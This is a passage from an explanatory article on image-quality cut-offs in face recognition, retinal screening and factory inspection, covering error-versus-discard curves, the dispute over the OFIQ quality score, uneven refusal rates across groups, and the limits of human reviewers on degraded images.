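| Moderate | Ship | $7.02 | $0.23 |
| Severe | Ship | $1.96 | $0.75 |

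Inspection is worth most for flags at the moderate level, which are closest to the line between scrapping and shipping. If inspection costs $1 per part, the factory should inspect every flagged part and ship every unflagged one, even at the severe level. A flag that is far too weak to justify scrapping a part can still justify inspecting it. Real inspectors make mistakes, so the true value of inspection is lower than calculated here.

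The factory could also let the system abstain on some parts, but unless somebody decides in advance where those parts go, they will probably go wherever is most convenient.

### How to read an error-versus-discard curve

All these options need a cut-off for when a picture is too poor to use. An error-versus-discard curve shows what a given cut-off would achieve, by plotting the error rate as a tester discards the lowest-scoring pictures one at a time. Yang's eight photographs, described earlier, give this curve:

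| Discarded so far | Quality score of the last one discarded | Did it match? | Failures among the rest | Failures with a perfect quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| 1 | 27 | No | 2 of 7 (29%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| 2 | 29 | Yes | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 3 | 32 | No | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 |
| 4 | 57 | Yes | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | 68 | Yes | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 3 |
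| 6 | 74 | No | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

With a useless quality score, the failure rate would stay at about 38% on average, however many photographs the tester discarded. A good score makes the curve of failure rate against discard rate fall steeply at the start, which matters most because few organisations can do without half their photographs. In *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ*, Busch (2026) recommends summarising the curve only up to a discard rate of 20%.

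Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms*, point out that the curve also depends on the recognition system and on the pairs of pictures in the test. In Yang's example, the three failures had similarity scores of 0.57, 0.60 and 0.72, and every other photograph scored at least 0.81. With a match threshold of 0.65, the photograph at 0.72 would have matched. Discarding three photographs would then lower the failure rate only from 2 in 8 to 1 in 5, a much smaller drop than before, even though the quality scores are the same.

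NIST's real tests compare airport webcam photographs with better ones, like those in visa applications. They start from a failure rate of 1% and average the results over 15 recognition programs. Neurotechnology, which makes such software, reports that its quality program cut the failure rate to 0.62% when 1% of the photographs were discarded and to 0.40% when 5% were. The best results of any program at the time were 0.53% and 0.31%.

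At these rates, 100 of 10,000 pairs fail before any photographs are discarded. The 100 photographs that Neurotechnology's program rated worst included about 39 of those failures, so the other 61 photographs would have matched. The next 400 included about 23 failures. Raising the discard rate from 1% to 5% therefore requires about 17 new photographs for each failure it prevents, even if every new photograph is good. That may be worthwhile for a passport, which its holder will use for years, but probably not at a gate where an officer can glance at the traveller instead.

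NIST found that the programs were best at picking out the least recognisable faces. When NIST set the threshold so that 5% of pairs initially failed, discarding photographs brought a smaller relative improvement. The programs also did worse on pictures from kiosks, where pose, lighting and background vary more.

All these curves measure only false negatives, so a cut-off that looks good on them might do nothing about false positives. Wayman (2022), in a presentation for the US Office of Biometric Identity Management, lists cases that need a broader method, including when policy forbids discarding images and when users want to know how quality affects false matches. Both conditions can apply to a police search, because there is often only one picture of the suspect and the main danger is a false match.

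### The dispute over a standard face quality score

In January 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published a study that tested OFIQ, the free program that computes the international standard's quality score for faces, with 16 commercial face recognition systems. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* reports that the researchers found the score had "extremely limited utility" for the department's purposes.

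One of their reasons was that the systems accurately matched many faces in pictures that OFIQ had rated as very poor. Rejecting low-scoring pictures also did not reduce errors by much, and taking another picture sometimes used up time and staff without significantly improving the quality. They thought the score might still help with choosing the best of several pictures of the same person.

Christoph Busch, who chairs the working group behind the standard, disagreed in Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*. He argues that the study's dataset size and choice of recognition systems make it less relevant to what OFIQ's users want to do. He also says that OFIQ has the best error-versus-discard curves in NIST's tests.

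The last claim is consistent with the department's finding, because NIST's test ranks quality scores against one another, and the best of them can still be a weak predictor. The objection about sample size is fair in principle, because failures are rare, and a test with 1,000 pairs and a 1% failure rate would have only ten. But it is less persuasive against the finding that many pictures with very low scores matched accurately, since that finding doesn't depend on counting rare failures.

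The two sides may also have different uses in mind. A poor picture in a passport or a database can cause trouble at every later comparison, so retaking it could prevent repeated problems, while a picture that an officer compares once and then deletes can fail only once. However, eu-LISA's *OFIQ FAQ* lists the immediate comparison of a live picture as one of the standard's uses, so poor results there would still count against the score.

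Evidence from the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, partly supports both sides. Biometric Update's *Face biometric image quality tool evolves with next ISO standard* reports that the agency ran the image quality tool OFIQ on 32 million pictures and compared 2 million same-person pairs with the ArcFace matcher. Quality scores had only a "weak to moderate" correlation with match scores, but predicted those scores better than any other factor the agency examined, including the age of the photograph.

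The agency chose a cut-off score of 25 for new pictures. Of the pictures it already uses, 23.7% score below that, and about 90% of these apparently still work for face recognition. If so, the cut-off would reject roughly nine usable pictures for every unusable one. Ryo Inoue, who presented the work, accepts that it rejects some good pictures, but thinks a retake is worthwhile if it produces consistently useful data. That is reasonable when the person is still in front of the camera, and the agency doesn't plan to apply the cut-off to old pictures.

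Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, links the problems with quality scores to improvements in face recognition. As matchers get better at handling poor images, fewer of those images fail, and a cut-off that once removed mostly failures starts to remove mostly images that would have succeeded. A cut-off therefore needs retesting whenever the recognition software changes. The ISO standard for face biometric data quality is already under revision, and a consultation on it closed on November 16, 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Consultation now open for ISO face biometric data quality standard* (2026).

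### Who gets refused

Refusing a poor picture shifts the burden to the person photographed, even though it looks like the cautious choice. The best-known case is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. They found that clinic conditions affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work.

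*AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, reports that screening in Thailand rejected 8% to 39% of images for poor quality, and mentions poor lighting and unreliable connections among the difficulties. If each patient had one image, a clinic that screened 50 people a day would leave four without a result at the lower rate and about 20 at the higher rate.

A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening*, made the default explicit by referring patients with ungradable images to a specialist. Of the 7,651 patients it analysed, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred for eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Since this figure combines the reasons, it doesn't show how many patients were referred only because their images were ungradable. For safety, specialists also checked every image, so they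 had as many to read as before.

Refusals are most common where trained staff are scarce. In a comparison reported by MDedge, a medical news service, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. One purpose of automated screening is to reach people who can't easily see an eye specialist, but their photographs would be refused most often.

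Refusals can affect detection more than the choice of model does. In the 2018 trial behind the first US clearance of such a system, the software detected 87.2% of patients with the disease. Suppose a system with that detection rate has the two refusal rates above, each photograph represents one patient, and the disease is equally common among refused and accepted patients. Without any follow-up, the system would find 0.575 × 87.2 = 50% of the cases in primary care and 0.855 × 87.2 = 75% in the specialty clinics. If half of the refused primary-care patients later saw a specialist who made no mistakes, the share of primary-care cases found would rise to 71%. A clinic could therefore find more cases by taking better photographs, or by making sure that patients keep their specialist appointments, than by using a slightly more accurate model.

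Patients whose images are rejected as ungradable may also be sicker than the rest. For instance, cataracts blur photographs of the retina, and they are more common in older people and people with diabetes. Treating "ungradable" as "probably fine" would then risk missing disease in the patients more likely to have it.

A quality cut-off for faces also affects groups unevenly. In UNHCR's data, women scored lower than men, and younger and older people scored lower than the middle-aged. Pictures from the African region scored lower than those from elsewhere, which Inoue attributes more to how well staff could control the lighting than to skin tone. Separate cut-offs for each group would be unfair in another way, because groups register together at the same sites and some would face a higher cut-off. If lighting is the main cause, better lamps would help more than changing the cut-off. An organisation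 can find such gaps only if it counts refusals by site and by group.

### Does a person do better?

The usual plan for a poor picture is to pass it to a person. This helps only if the person does better than the software on that kind of picture or has information the software lacks. Suppose an inspector looks at the same severely degraded photographs as the system, detects half of the defects and wrongly flags 20% of the sound parts. If 2% of parts are defective, about 5% of the parts the inspector flags really are defective, compared with 4% for the system, so the second opinion adds little. To do better, the inspector would have to look at the part itself.

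Merino and colleagues asked 100 people whether a sharp picture and a very low-resolution one showed the same man. With 10 pixels between the eyes, people were right 50.7% of the time, which is about chance, and with 5 pixels they were right 35.9% of the time. Accuracy could fall below chance because the researchers chose difficult pairs, in which a resemblance can be misleading. People's average confidence was still 77% at 10 pixels and 70.7% at 5, so their confidence, like that of many models, was a poor guide to their accuracy.

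The participants had no training, but training may not prevent errors on poor pictures. Merino and colleagues cite an earlier study in which forensic experts' accuracy fell from 94–99% on the best pictures to 45–54% on the worst. They also note that a US forensic standards group gives a minimum number of pixels between the eyes for face recognition software, but that nobody has clearly defined a minimum for the people who check its results.

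A quality check also has to change what happens next. In the first publicly known wrongful arrest after a face search, in Detroit, police rated the surveillance picture as poor, but the search went ahead. Two programs returned 243 candidates each. An old licence photograph of Williams, the man arrested, was ninth on one list. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list. An analyst who had noted the picture's poor quality still found several features that seemed to match. Williams's absence from the second list was only a weak reason for doubt, because the program that produced it was older.

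Human reviewers can catch some of face recognition software's false matches when the pictures are good. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, 801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs of good-quality faces. Nine of the pairs showed different people whom a commercial program had scored as similar, three at each of three thresholds. The volunteers caught fewer false matches at stricter thresholds, because the only wrong pairs that pass a strict threshold are people who look very much alike. A stricter threshold therefore produces fewer false matches, but those that remain are harder for a reviewer to catch, so an organisation that combines a strict threshold with human review can't simply multiply their separate success rates.

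With only nine false matches per program, a few unusually similar faces could account for the differences between programs. The study also didn't test poor-quality images, though its review of earlier research mentions that people can make a team less accurate by overruling correct results or missing wrong ones, especially when image quality is poor.

Before relying on human review, an organisation should measure reviewers' detection and false-positive rates at each level of degradation, using the pictures that the software will pass to them. An average over all pictures would overstate their accuracy, since they will mostly see degraded ones.

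### What to show the person who decides

The same research shows that people often misjudge what an AI system can do and make worse decisions as a result. To help them, a message should give the chance of a defect rather than the system's accuracy at the current level of degradation. When 2% of parts are defective, the system's accuracy on severely degraded photographs is 79%. An inspector who sees a flag beside "accuracy at this level: 79%" may think that a defect is likely, when the chance is 4%. A better message would be "This photograph is severely degraded. About 1 in 25 parts flagged in photographs like this has a defect." For an unflagged part, the message should give the chance of a missed defect, about 1 in 66, next to the overall defect rate of 1 in 50.

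To test whether such messages improve decisions, researchers could randomly assign inspectors to see the flag alone, the flag with the system's overall accuracy, or the flag with the chance of a defect at that photograph's level of degradation. All the inspectors would judge the same realistic mix of parts, and the researchers would add up the cost of each group's misses and false alarms at every level. Asking inspectors whether the message helped wouldn't be enough, because people can like a warning and still ignore it. Results on clean photographs matter as much as results on degraded ones, because frequent warnings could make inspectors distrust flags that are usually right.

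When the costs are known and the inspector has only the photograph, software can apply the cost rule and send each part to scrap, shipping or hand inspection, so the factory doesn't need a message. The message is useful when the inspector knows something the software doesn't, such as that a machine on the line broke a tool an hour ago.
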